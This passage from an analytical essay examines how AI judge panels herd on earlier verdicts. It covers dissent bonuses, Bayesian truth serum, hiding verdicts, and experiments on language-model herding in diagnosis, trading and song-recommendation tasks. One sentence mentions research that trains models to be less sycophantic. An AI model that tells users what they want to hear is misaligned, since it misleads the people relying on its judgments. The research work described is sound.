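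Mann found a wide range of β that beat the ordinary reward, except on very hard questions, where q is close to one half. The range was wider for larger groups and grew very quickly as questions became easier. The two-signal model from the first section shows why difficulty matters. In that model, nine judges' verdicts stay fully informative until one side has a majority if β is between Q^(3/4) and Q^(5/4). That range is 5.2 to 15.6 for judges who are right 90% of the time, 1.68 to 2.38 for judges who are right two times in three, and only 1.16 to 1.29 for judges who are right 55% of the time.

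This is a problem for AI panels, which usually grade a mixture of easy and hard cases. A developer might halve the reward because judges are right two times in three on average. But on the hardest cases, where a lone judge would be right less than about 59% of the time, halving makes the second judge contradict the first whatever its own signal. Mann suggests starting with weak competition and raising it gradually to find the best level, but the developer would have to measure majority accuracy at each step.

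### A fixed bonus in the two-signal model

A flat bonus, b, is simpler to administer. The calculations below illustrate its effects and are not experimental results. They assume the two-signal model with q = 2/3, a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, and judges who understand the payoffs and reason correctly about each other.

Suppose that a judge thinks the popular verdict has probability P of being right. It expects P from agreeing and (1 − P) + b from dissenting, so it dissents if b is greater than 2P − 1. For its verdict to reveal its signal, b must be large enough to make a judge with a contrary signal dissent, but too small to make a judge with a supporting signal do so. If all the verdicts so far have been informative, the limits are:

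| Lead | P with a contrary signal | P with a supporting signal | b must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0 and 3/5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1/3 and 7/9 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 16/17 | 3/5 and 15/17 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 32/33 | 7/9 and 31/33 |

No single bonus works at every lead, because the range for a lead of 1 ends where the range for a lead of 3 begins. A bonus below 1/3 changes nothing, since judges still start copying at a lead of 2. If judges with evenly balanced evidence tossed a coin instead of following their own signals, even a tiny bonus would help slightly by settling those ties in favor of dissent. A bonus above 3/5 makes the second judge contradict the first regardless of what it has seen.

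Between 1/3 and 3/5, a flat bonus postpones the cascade from a lead of 2 to a lead of 3. By then the odds on the popular verdict are 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. In a very long sequence, the panel would settle on the wrong answer one time in nine instead of one time in five. For nine judges, the results are:

| Payoff | Majority accuracy | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 79.5% | 74.8% |
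| Flat bonus of 0.5 | 84.5% | 74.5% |
| Flat bonus of 0.7 | 79.7% | 62.6% |
| Flat bonus above 1 | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Full independence | 85.5% | 66.7% |

A bonus of 0.5 raises majority accuracy by five points and lowers individual accuracy by only 0.3. Moving from that bonus to full independence raises majority accuracy by one more point but lowers individual accuracy by about eight. The first few informative verdicts provide most of the benefit to the panel. After that, a judge who ignores a lead of 3 usually gives up a correct verdict for little further benefit.

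The developer could avoid much of that eight-point loss. Under full independence, judges keep following their own signals even after five of the nine have agreed and the result is settled. If the developer used Mann's schedule until one side had five votes and then switched back to the ordinary reward, the remaining judges would copy the majority. Majority accuracy would still be 85.5%, and individual accuracy would be 72.2%.

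Larger bonuses cause too much dissent. At 0.7, the second judge always dissents, so the others learn nothing from its verdict, which is usually wrong. Almost all the gain in majority accuracy disappears, and judges are right less often than they would be alone. With a bonus above 1, every judge who sees a lead votes against it, so the panel always splits five to four and the ninth judge decides the result.

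The effect of the bonus depends on panel size. With three judges, a bonus of 0.5 lowers individual accuracy from 69.1% to 66.7% and leaves majority accuracy unchanged. With five, it raises majority accuracy to 79.0%, the level independent judges would reach, but lowers individual accuracy by about two points. With 25, it raises majority accuracy from 80.0% to 88.7% and individual accuracy from 78.1% to 82.7%, because so many judges come late enough to benefit from a better-founded cascade.

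So even a developer who cares only about individual accuracy may want some dissent early on. Smith, Sørensen and Tian reached a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Informational herding, optimal experimentation, and contrarianism*. They asked what behavior would maximize everyone's payoffs over time if people considered how their choices inform those who come later. They found that some herding is still worthwhile, but that it should start less readily the more one values later people's payoffs.

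### Bonuses that grow with the lead

A bonus paid only for correct dissent still has to be adjusted to the popular verdict's lead. If the popular verdict pays 1 when correct, the less popular one has to pay between 1 and 4 at a lead of 1, between 2 and 8 at a lead of 2, and between 4 and 16 at a lead of 3. A fixed bonus of 2 makes a correct dissent worth 3, which is within the range at leads of 1 and 2 but too low at a lead of 3. This fixed bonus produces the same accuracy as the flat bonus of 0.5. Mann's schedule makes a correct dissent worth 2, 4 and 8 times as much as a correct popular verdict at these leads, which is always within the range.

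A bonus for dissent can also work if it grows with the majority's lead. With nine judges and q = 2/3, a bonus of 0.22 for each vote in the lead keeps every verdict informative until one side has a majority. A fee of 0.22 for each earlier verdict that a judge matches has the same effect, so the Early bird design could in principle work on such a panel with a higher fee. However, the right amount depends on how accurate the judges are. An amount of 0.22 works exactly as intended if a lone judge is right between about 63% and 69% of the time, while Mann's halving rule works from about 64% to 72%.

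In long sequences, a growing fee can lead many agents to choose against their own beliefs. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues work through a fee of 0.1 per earlier identical choice. Agents eventually become so sure of the answer that no private signal could change their minds, but they still won't join the popular side once it is more than ten choices ahead. The lead then alternates between 9 and 10 forever, and about half of the agents choose the answer they believe to be wrong. The group does learn more with the fee, however. Eyster and colleagues calculate that with signals that are right two times in three, the agents' shared confidence in one answer must end up at 96% or more, compared with at most 80% when there is no fee.

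Eyster and colleagues also describe a charge that avoids this. Each agent pays an amount equal to the share of its predecessors who made the same choice, so if 70% have chosen A, choosing A costs 0.7 and choosing B costs 0.3. In an endless sequence, beliefs converge on the truth and the proportion of correct choices approaches 100%. With a charge twice as large, it would approach only 75%. These are long-run results, though. On a small panel, the second judge would have to pay 1 to agree with the first, which is the most it could earn, so it would always dissent.

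All these figures are for judges with equally good signals. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* showed that a modest bonus can start a cascade sooner if some judges have stronger evidence than others. Suppose that one signal in ten is right 85% of the time, the rest are right 75% of the time, and judges can't tell which kind another judge has. Without a bonus, a second judge with a weak contrary signal copies the first, because the first judge's signal is, on average, slightly better than a weak one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, and a third judge with a strong contrary signal will still dissent.

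Adding a flat bonus of 0.1 is enough to make the second judge dissent on a weak contrary signal, so if the second judge agrees, it must have supporting evidence of its own. Two matching verdicts therefore give odds of about 10 to 1 that they are right. A strong contrary signal lowers these odds only to 1.8 to 1, and the bonus is too small to make dissent worthwhile. The third judge copies the earlier verdicts whatever its signal, and so does every judge after it. Panels that mix strong and weak models would have signals of unequal quality, so a developer can't assume that a bonus is harmless just because it is too small to cause needless dissent.

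### Hiding the verdicts instead

One objection is that hiding the judges' verdicts from each other makes them just as independent without a reward. A developer who does this doesn't need to know q or the right answers, or rely on judges to respond sensibly to a reward.

Mann replies that members of real groups are hard to isolate from one another. Members of juries, hiring boards and central-bank committees usually talk before they vote. Even where people seem to decide separately, they can learn about earlier decisions indirectly. Reviewers of a scientific paper write their reports alone, for example, but they may know the author's reputation, which reflects what past reviewers thought.

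This reply is weak when one developer runs the whole panel, because the developer decides what goes into each judge's instructions and can leave out the other verdicts. A judge told which model wrote the answer might still be influenced by something like the author's reputation. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score answers to 58 questions, first without the author's name and then with it. Some scores changed. For instance, Qwen3 32B scored GPT OSS 120B's factual answers 1.41 points higher on average when the name was included. But the evidence is weak, because only three of the 36 pairings of judge and author in their two main sets of results differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. In any case, a developer can leave out the author's name as easily as the earlier verdicts.

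Mann's reply is stronger when different organizations run the judges. An operator may say that its judge worked blind, but nobody else can check. Pardasani and Singh propose a two-stage protocol for this. Each judge publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its score combined with a secret random number before it learns who wrote the answer. It then publishes the score and the random number so that anyone can verify that they match the fingerprint. Their protocol hides the author's identity, but the same method could hide verdicts until every judge has committed to one. The random number is essential there because, with only two possible verdicts, anyone could otherwise compute both fingerprints and see which one matched. The protocol would not stop two operators from privately telling each other their verdicts, so a payoff for dissent might still be useful in that case.

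Some panels let judges communicate because one judge may notice something that another has missed. A developer can keep this benefit by collecting a blind verdict from each judge before they communicate. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* notes that recent experiments found group decisions improved when people could revise their votes after seeing the independent votes of others, but argues that the effect turns negative if people don't vote independently first. For AI judges, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends rating an answer blind and then reporting whether interaction changes the rating. A developer who keeps both sets of verdicts can also take the majority from the blind set.

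Verdicts can be hidden from only some of the judges. According to both of the original 1992 papers on cascades, a group does better if some of its early members decide in isolation. In the nine-judge example, if the first five judges vote blind and the last four see everything, majority accuracy is 84.3% and individual accuracy is 73.6%. That is almost as good as the well-chosen flat bonus on both measures. If the first seven vote blind, majority accuracy is the full 85.5% and individual accuracy is 70.5%, which is higher than when every verdict is hidden. These gains come from the order in which information is released, so no judge needs to understand a reward scheme.

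Paying for dissent is therefore most useful where nobody can reliably hide earlier verdicts from the judges, but someone controls what the judges earn. Online reviews may meet these conditions. Most AI panels in use today probably don't, because the developer who would set the payoff usually also controls what the judges see.

### Paying judges when the answer is unknown

Mann's rewards require an answer key, which AI panels often lack. A flat bonus for dissent can be paid without one, but the calculations above also assume a reward of 1 for being correct, which does require an answer key. If the bonus were the only payment, a judge with no other reason to be accurate would always dissent. A developer could rely on the model's existing tendency to give accurate verdicts, but would then have to guess how large the bonus can be before it outweighs that tendency. Later experiments address whether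 models respond to promised payments at all.

One solution is to check only a sample of cases. The published version of Mann's paper notes that a random reward leads to the same choices as a guaranteed one with the same expected value. A developer could therefore have human experts check one case in ten, chosen at random, and pay ten times the usual reward on those cases. Judges who maximize their expected reward would then make the same choices as if every case were checked. But their feedback would be less reliable, so judges that learn from experience would take longer to adapt. The developer can also mix in cases with known answers, as long as the judges can't recognize them.

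The developer needs to choose the audited cases at random or adjust the payments for how the cases were chosen. Random checks are not always the best use of an expert's time. *JuryProbe* (2026), for example, describes a system that picks out cases where a panel has accepted a claim but its judges may share the same error, and sends them for checking against evidence. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but rewarding judges only in those cases would be risky. Suppose the developer checks only unanimous acceptances and pays only on checked cases. A judge that dissents then prevents the check and earns nothing, even if it is right, so the payments would encourage judges to agree.

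The remedy is to check some cases of every kind and give larger rewards for those less likely to be checked. If the developer checks half of the unanimous verdicts and a tenth of the split ones, a correct verdict that is checked should earn 2 if it was unanimous and 10 if it was split. The expected reward for a correct verdict is then 1 in both cases.

A more radical solution uses no right answers at all. Drazen Prelec proposed it in 2004 under the name Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For a judge who gives verdict k, the score is

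ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of judges who gave verdict k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The second term rewards good predictions. It sums over all possible verdicts, and p_j is the judge's own prediction for verdict j. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The constant α sets how much predictions count.

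The score rewards an answer for being more common than judges predicted, whereas a bonus for dissent rewards the less popular answer. If 40% of judges say "incorrect" when the typical prediction was 25%, that verdict earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "correct" earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. If only 20% say "incorrect" with the same prediction, that verdict earns −0.22 and "correct" earns 0.06.

Honest reports earn a higher expected score because a judge's own evidence affects what it expects others to say. In a very large panel in the two-signal model with q = 2/3, a judge with a signal for "correct" thinks the answer has a 2/3 chance of being correct, so it expects 5/9 of the panel to say so. A judge with the opposite signal expects only 4/9. If the answer is correct, 2/3 of the judges will say so, which is more than either group predicted. The verdict "correct" then earns 0.26 and "incorrect"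 earns −0.36. If the answer is incorrect, these scores are reversed. A judge with a signal for "correct" therefore expects 0.05 from reporting it and −0.16 from reporting the opposite, as long as the others are honest.

This works only if the judges report privately and at the same time. If the panel were visible, the last judge could use the earlier verdicts and predictions to work out which verdict would score better, then give that one regardless of its own evidence. Predictions would also reveal little about each judge's evidence, because a judge who has watched five others say "correct" bases its prediction mainly on those verdicts. If everyone predicts that the rest will copy, and they do, the popular verdict is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. But if one judge in nine says "incorrect" when the typical prediction was 1%, that verdict scores ln(11.1), or about 2.4, whether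 or not it reflects the judge's own evidence. The score would then work much like an excessive flat bonus for dissent.

Bayesian truth serum therefore cannot stop cascades on a panel whose judges see each other's verdicts, because its conditions require those verdicts to be hidden. It can give independent judges a reason to report honestly when nobody can check the answer. Prelec's original proof also assumed a very large group whose members share the same background beliefs. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for small groups, which are closer to an AI panel.

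Researchers have begun to use these methods with language models. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to make models less likely to tell users what they want to hear. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method called peer prediction, which scores a model by how much its answer helps another model predict a third model's answer. Both methods reward answers for their statistical relationship to other answers, so if most of the models misread a question in the same way, an honest report of that misreading can score well.

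Mann had already studied groups whose members rely on the same evidence. In an earlier paper with Dirk Helbing, *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (2016), rewarding people for being right in a minority encourages them to attend to different evidence, not just to report the information they each hold independently.

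## Language models with private signals: diagnosis tasks and a trading game

The calculations for nine-judge panels assume that each judge weighs its own signal correctly, works out what earlier judges must have seen, and responds to the payoff. Researchers can test these assumptions on language models by putting a private signal, its reliability and other people's choices into the prompt. In one of two such experiments, models relied heavily on their peers, sometimes too heavily. In the other, they mostly ignored earlier choices, even when copying would have paid.

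### A symptom and up to three colleagues

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) moves Anderson and Holt's guessing task into three professional settings. In the medical one, a model played a clinician deciding between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis (an inflammation of the lower bowel), which were initially equally likely. It received one symptom, such as vomiting, that pointed to the right illness 66.7% of the time. It then saw the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, each of whom would also be right 66.7% of the time without other information. In the legal setting, the model predicted acquittal or conviction from one fact about a case, with a stated reliability of 55%. In the investment setting, it classed a startup as a venture capital or a conservative investment, with a stated reliability of 70%.

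Nine models took part, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model completed the 52 trials in each setting three times, reasoning step by step before giving a verdict and a confidence level.

The models' confidence was close to the values given by Bayes' rule. In the medical setting, it averaged 66%, 77% and 86%, where Bayes' rule gives 67%, 80% and 89%. The largest gap in any setting was about seven points. The models chose the likelier answer at least 85% of the time when the evidence favored it by a single signal, and almost always when the evidence was stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o4-mini were the most dependable on weak evidence, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small were the least.

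The experimenters then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A piece of evidence with weight w multiplies the model's odds by q/(1 − q) raised to the power w, so a weight of 1 gives the correct update.

| Setting | Stated reliability | Weight on own signal | Weight on each peer | Chose own signal when the evidence balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
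| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The experimenters conclude that high uncertainty pushes models from weighing evidence towards something like human groupthink. Part of this may simply be that models adjusted to the stated reliability in the right direction, but not by enough. Converted back into odds, the weights imply that models treated a peer as right about 58% of the time in the legal setting, 61% in the medical one and 65% in the investment one. Adjusting too little would by itself produce a weight above 1 when the true figure is close to 50%. It can't explain why models gave their own signal, with the same stated reliability of 55%, a weight of only 0.81. But each reliability was also paired with a different story, so the subject or the wording may have contributed to the legal result.

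Labeling a peer as human or AI made no detectable difference to its weight.

These weights affect how early copying starts. In the legal setting, one contrary peer outweighs a model's own signal, so the second judge would tend to copy the first. In the investment setting, outweighing it takes two peers, as in the standard model. How judges handle ties also affects accuracy. Suppose judges with q = 2/3 follow their own signal in only 54% of ties, as in the medical setting, and copy once the lead reaches two. In a long sequence, the panel would then settle on the right verdict about 72% of the time, compared with 80% if judges always followed their own signal in a tie.

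The weights also affect how large a flat bonus would have to be. When a third judge's signal contradicts two matching verdicts and the judge follows Bayes' rule, the smallest bonus that makes it dissent is 0.10 of the reward for a correct verdict at 55% reliability, 0.33 at 66.7% and 0.40 at 70%. If the judge instead acted on the confidence that the estimated weights imply, the smallest bonus would be 0.23, 0.26 and 0.24 respectively. A developer who calculated the bonus from the judges' true reliability would set it too low for the legal cases and higher than necessary for the other two.

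One limit of the design is that the peers were scripted. No model saw another model's verdict, so no cascade could form.

### A price that moves with every trade

In the second experiment, models did act in sequence. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models as the traders in a game that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in turn, and each may buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Before trading, each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier trades. A buyer earns the asset's value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value.

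A computer sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. If every trader follows their own signal, the price and the values look like this:

| Trades so far | Price | Expected value with a good signal | Expected value with a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| One buy | 70 | 84.5 | 50 |
| Two buys | 84.5 | 92.7 | 70 |
| Three buys | 92.7 | 96.7 | 84.5 |

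After two buys, a trader with a bad signal still thinks the asset is probably worth 100. In the ordinary cascade model, this trader would copy the crowd. Here, the price is 84.5 and the asset is worth only 70 on average given what the trader knows, so the trader does better to sell. The price already includes everything the earlier trades revealed, so a trader can profit only from their own signal. The expected value is always above the price after a good signal and below it after a bad one, so traders should follow their own signals and no cascade should start, however long the run of buys.

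The price therefore builds in a reward for dissent of exactly the size Mann derived. At price p, choosing correctly between buying and selling earns 2(100 − p) more than choosing wrongly if the asset is worth 100, and 2p more if it is worth 0. After two buys, being right against the crowd earns 84.5/15.5, or about 5.4, times as much as being right with it. The odds that the crowd is right are (7/3)², also about 5.4, so the rewards match those under Mann's rule. Both the price and Mann's rule require known signal reliabilities and a right answer that is eventually revealed.

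Cipriani and Guarino also used a version in which the price moves too slowly. Traders learn that the price-setting computer treats most trades as random noise, although nearly all of them come from traders with signals. After several buys, the asset can be worth more than its price even to someone with a bad signal, so copying becomes profitable. Hansen and Lee added a version with the price fixed at 50, which removes the payoff for dissent and recreates the ordinary cascade model.

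### What the models did with the price

Hansen and Lee averaged results across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In every round, each model stated what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so its answers show whether the signal affected its decision.

| Price | Followed own signal, professionals | Followed own signal, models | Same trade with either signal, professionals | Same trade with either signal, models | Copying was best, models |
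|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves fully | 45.7% | 61.0% | 19.0% | 9.4% | Never |
| Moves slowly | 50.9% | 97.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 36.6% of decisions |
| Fixed | Not tested | 99.65% | Not tested | 0% | 38.4% of decisions |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft. Hansen and Lee (2025) reported lower figures in a preliminary July 2025 draft with three models, where 56% to 92% of decisions followed the signal and 0% to 5% were in cascades. The Federal Reserve version from September 2025 has four models and the same results as the March 2026 draft. In all versions, the cascade rate among the professionals is around 20%, which fits the fully moving price but not the slow one.

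Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but doing so often loses money when the price is slow or fixed. In one slow-price round, the earlier trades included four buys and one sale, and the price stood at about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, and sold. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even with that bad signal.

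The same mistake explains the cascades in the first row, all of which went against the crowd. A model that considers only its own signal values the asset at 70 or 30, so it will sell on either signal once the price passes 70 and buy on either signal once the price falls below 30. When the price had dropped to 15.52, for example, one model bought on a bad signal because 30 was more than 15.52, although the price and the signal together implied a value of only about 7. Ignoring history also explains many of the cases in which a model followed one signal and declined to trade on the other, which made up 29.5% of decisions with the fully moving price. At a price of exactly 30, for instance, trading on a bad signal seemed to offer no gain.

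Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the models' written reasons. In 63% of the passages in each version, the models valued the asset from the private signal alone. Llama 3, by contrast, mentioned the earlier trades or the market trend in two-thirds of its passages when the price was fixed, but it still followed its own signal every time. Stated reasons may not show what produced a choice, though here they mostly match the trades.

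A judge that already ignores the crowd doesn't need a payoff for dissent, and paying it can make the panel less accurate. Suppose that nine judges with q = 2/3 form their beliefs only from their own signals but do respond to Mann's halving rewards. At a lead of one, a judge with a supporting signal is indifferent between the two verdicts, and at a lead of two every judge dissents. If indifferent judges follow their signals, the panel always splits five to four. Its majority is then right 79.5% of the time, the same level as in an ordinary cascade, and the average judge is right 53.3% of the time. Without the payoff, the same judges would report their signals, and the majority would be right 85.5% of the time and the average judge 66.7%.

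This evidence is limited. Each model made roughly 250 decisions per version, but these came from only four sessions, with the same asset values and signals for every model. The prompts also included each trader's own earlier decisions and reasons. In the first round there are no trades to consider, so valuing the asset at 70 or 30 is correct, and a model may have repeated that calculation in later rounds. Longer games didn't change the result much, and the models still never herded in games with 20 rounds and a slow-moving price.

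### Changing the instructions, the stakes and the colors

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which they told the models when copying was the best choice, instructing them "to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal." With the slow price, the models then herded in 47.4% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the game's currency. With the fixed price, they herded correctly in 44.4% of all decisions, and herding was best in 50.9%. The models differed widely. With the slow price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded correctly in 75% of decisions, and Nova Pro never did. The models that herded were following an instruction, so these results don't show that they could infer anything from the trades.

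Asking a model to play a role had less effect. Hansen and Lee tried four roles: a typical human driven partly by greed and fear, a professional trader, a robo-adviser and a perfectly rational agent. None of them herded when the price moved fully. The "human" followed its own signal most often, in 90% of decisions.

Changing the stakes had almost no effect. Hansen and Lee set the value of the game's currency at zero pounds per unit in one run and a million in another. With the slow price, models followed their own signals in 97.3% and 95.2% of decisions, respectively. Hansen and Lee take this to mean that the models do not respond to monetary incentives as people do. But any exchange rate above zero multiplies every payoff by the same amount, so the best trade stays the same. A bonus for dissent changes what one verdict earns relative to the other, as the price does in this game. The models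 did respond to the price. Nearly all their written reasons compared it with the asset's expected value, and they traded against the crowd regardless of their signal only when the price had moved far enough. Their mistakes were mainly in estimating that value.

Changing the colors of the signals had the most surprising effect. The original game used white for good news and blue for bad, and switching to green for good and red for bad made little difference. When Hansen and Lee reversed the new colors, so that red meant good news, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51% with the slow price and 23% with the fixed one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, even though the instructions explained the colors, and Llama 3 began to herd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, was largely unaffected, so newer models may be less prone to this error.

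### A proof that Bayesian agents herd

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove that a sequence of agents built around language models will herd in finite time with probability 1. In each agent, a language model reads a text and reduces it to a simple observation, such as whether a post contains hate speech. A separate program then updates the probability of each possible truth by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

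The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible truths, observations and actions, and that the program has access to the reliability of the observations. Observations are private, but everyone sees the actions. The result also holds if each agent can see the observations of a fixed number of agents just before it, as long as it then ignores those agents' actions.

The proof uses the fact that a correctly updated public belief is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present one. Such a belief must eventually settle. As long as actions reveal observations, each action moves the belief by a noticeable amount, so it can settle only when actions stop revealing them. With two possible truths and observations that are right 80% of the time, this happens once the public belief in either one passes 80%. Jain and Krishnamurthy illustrate the result with agents that use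 Mixtral-8x7B to judge whether a user spreads hate speech. Both runs they show end in a cascade, one of them on the wrong verdict.

They also work out how a central controller could pay agents from outside companies to delay herding. With two possible truths and two actions, the best policy is to pay until the public belief in one of the answers passes a single cutoff, and then stop, because the payment needed grows with that belief. The payment depends on the action and not on whether it is correct, so it resembles a flat bonus, except that its size changes with the strength of the evidence.

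In these agents, however, the program interprets earlier verdicts, not the language model, and it responds to the payment because its cost formula includes one. The theorem holds for any sensor with the stated properties, but it does not predict how a model will behave when it reads the earlier verdicts itself. Hansen and Lee's fixed-price game comes close to the theorem's conditions, but the models in it never herded. The models violated the assumption that agents update correctly on what others do.

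### When the prompt gives no reliabilities

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in both experiments, so the different results can't be due only to the choice of models. The prompts are a more likely reason. In the diagnosis task, the model received a reliability for each peer and only had to combine the numbers. In the trading game, it received a reliability for its own signal but had to infer from each trade what the trader had probably seen. The models combined the stated reliabilities fairly well but mostly neglected to infer signals from trades, even though inference from other people's choices starts a cascade in the theory. All of the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and current models may do better.

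This is awkward for developers, because telling AI judges how reliable their peers are might help them weigh the verdicts properly and so give them a reason to copy that they would otherwise have missed.

In real grading, a judge seldom has either number. A developer could estimate an average reliability by testing judges alone on cases with known answers, but, as with Mann's halving rule, one average doesn't suit both hard and easy cases. The private signal is also harder to isolate. A symptom or a color stays the same whatever the peers conclude, but a judge grading an essay has to form its own view by reading, and if the earlier verdicts are in the same prompt, they may influence which faults it notices. The judge would then have no independent signal to weigh against the verdicts, and a bonus couldn't lead it to report one.

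Groups of language models can sometimes reach good judgments without being told how reliable their signals are. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues connected 12 copies of the model gpt-oss-120b in one network and 23 in another, and had them identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a new descriptive tag, such as "crime", and revised its probabilities, then saw its neighbors' probabilities and revised again. Nobody told the agents how informative a tag was, and in the larger network some tags were deliberately misleading. Beliefs in both networks still converged on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*, and closely followed a standard formula in which agents average their neighbors' beliefs.

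This design is protected from cascades because the agents shared probabilities instead of only verdicts, and because new tags kept arriving after the group had begun to agree. A panel of AI judges that share only their verdicts on a single unchanging answer has neither protection.

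## Language-model populations that see a running count

The diagnosis task used scripted peers, and the models in the trading game mostly ignored earlier trades, so neither experiment shows whether a herd can grow from language models' own choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this by repeating Music Lab, Salganik, Dodds and Watts's 2006 experiment. In the original, people listened to unfamiliar songs and chose which to download. Most were split into separate groups and saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, because each group built on whatever its first members happened to like.

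### Forty-eight songs in seventeen worlds

Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and gave the models only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It picked four of the 48 titles, read their lyrics and chose which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

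The experiment had 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models. In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each and showed the counts beside the song titles. Eight of these listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most popular songs first. The agents exchanged no arguments in any of the worlds.

Divergence, the first of the two main measures, compares each song's share of recommendations in a world with counts (p) with its share in the independent world (r). It is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over all songs. Suppose there are two songs, and independent agents split 60% to 40% between them. If a world with counts ends at 90% to 10%, its divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. If it ends at 10% to 90%, the divergence is higher, at 0.55, because the crowd has settled on the song that fewer agents liked on their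 own.

Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between parallel worlds. If the first song gets 90% in two worlds and 10% in a third, the three pairs of worlds differ by 0, 80 and 80 points, an average of 53. If it gets 90% in all three, unpredictability is zero, even though every world has diverged from the independent world.

### The pull of the first thirty agents

Seeing counts moved every model away from its independent choices. Mean divergence was about nine times the human level when the list was in random order, and about four times when it was sorted by count. The gap narrowed because sorting the list affected people more than models. Unlike most of the models, people favored titles near the top even when the order was random.

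Parallel worlds running the same model also ended up with very different song shares. With ordered lists, a song's share differed between two worlds by 2.4 percentage points on average, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. Making one world's recommendations match another's would mean moving 57% of them to different songs, compared with 7% for two groups of independent agents.

The table shows how closely the songs' popularity matched their popularity in the independent world, and how closely the first 30 agents' choices matched those of all later agents. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

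| Population | Counts shown: independent world | Counts shown: first 30 | Ordered list: independent world | Ordered list: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents are only 4% of a world. Some of their correlation with later agents would exist without any influence, because they run on the same model and so have similar tastes. But taste does not seem to explain all of it, because the 1,440 independent agents should then have been the better predictor, and they were in only one of the 26 combinations of model and condition (GPT-5 with a randomly ordered list). At the other extreme, for the small model Gemma 3 4B with ordered lists, the correlation was 0.998 with the first 30 agents and 0.118 with the independent world.

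Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ordered lists. Models that scored higher on a general capability index also diverged less, most clearly with ordered lists (a rank correlation of −0.85). Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks and incentives to agree could increase herding.

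An earlier experiment found the opposite relationship with capability. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, asked agents to choose between two indistinguishable options, and the more capable models followed the majority more. The two findings are compatible if capable models follow the majority mainly when they have little other information. A capable AI judge might then decide for itself on cases it can assess but follow the majority on cases it can't, where an early mistake is also more likely.

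### Herds that don't correct themselves

Human cascades in the laboratory often broke without any bonus, and the Music Lab crowds drifted back towards the better-liked songs. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds, and the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 with ordered lists. Among the models, some worlds moved closer to the ranking and others moved away, and with ordered lists the average change was close to zero. This is weaker evidence against models such as GPT-5, which had strayed less and so had less to correct. With longer runs, the models' worlds might also have moved back towards the independent ranking, but a panel of nine judges won't get 720 turns.

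Waiting for a cascade to break is therefore a weaker remedy for language models than for people, which strengthens the case for intervening. It is less clear that the intervention should be a payoff, because judges can't respond to a bonus for the less popular verdict without knowing which verdict that is, and the count alone was enough to start these herds. If the bonus is too weak, the developer will have shown the judges a harmful cue without any benefit.

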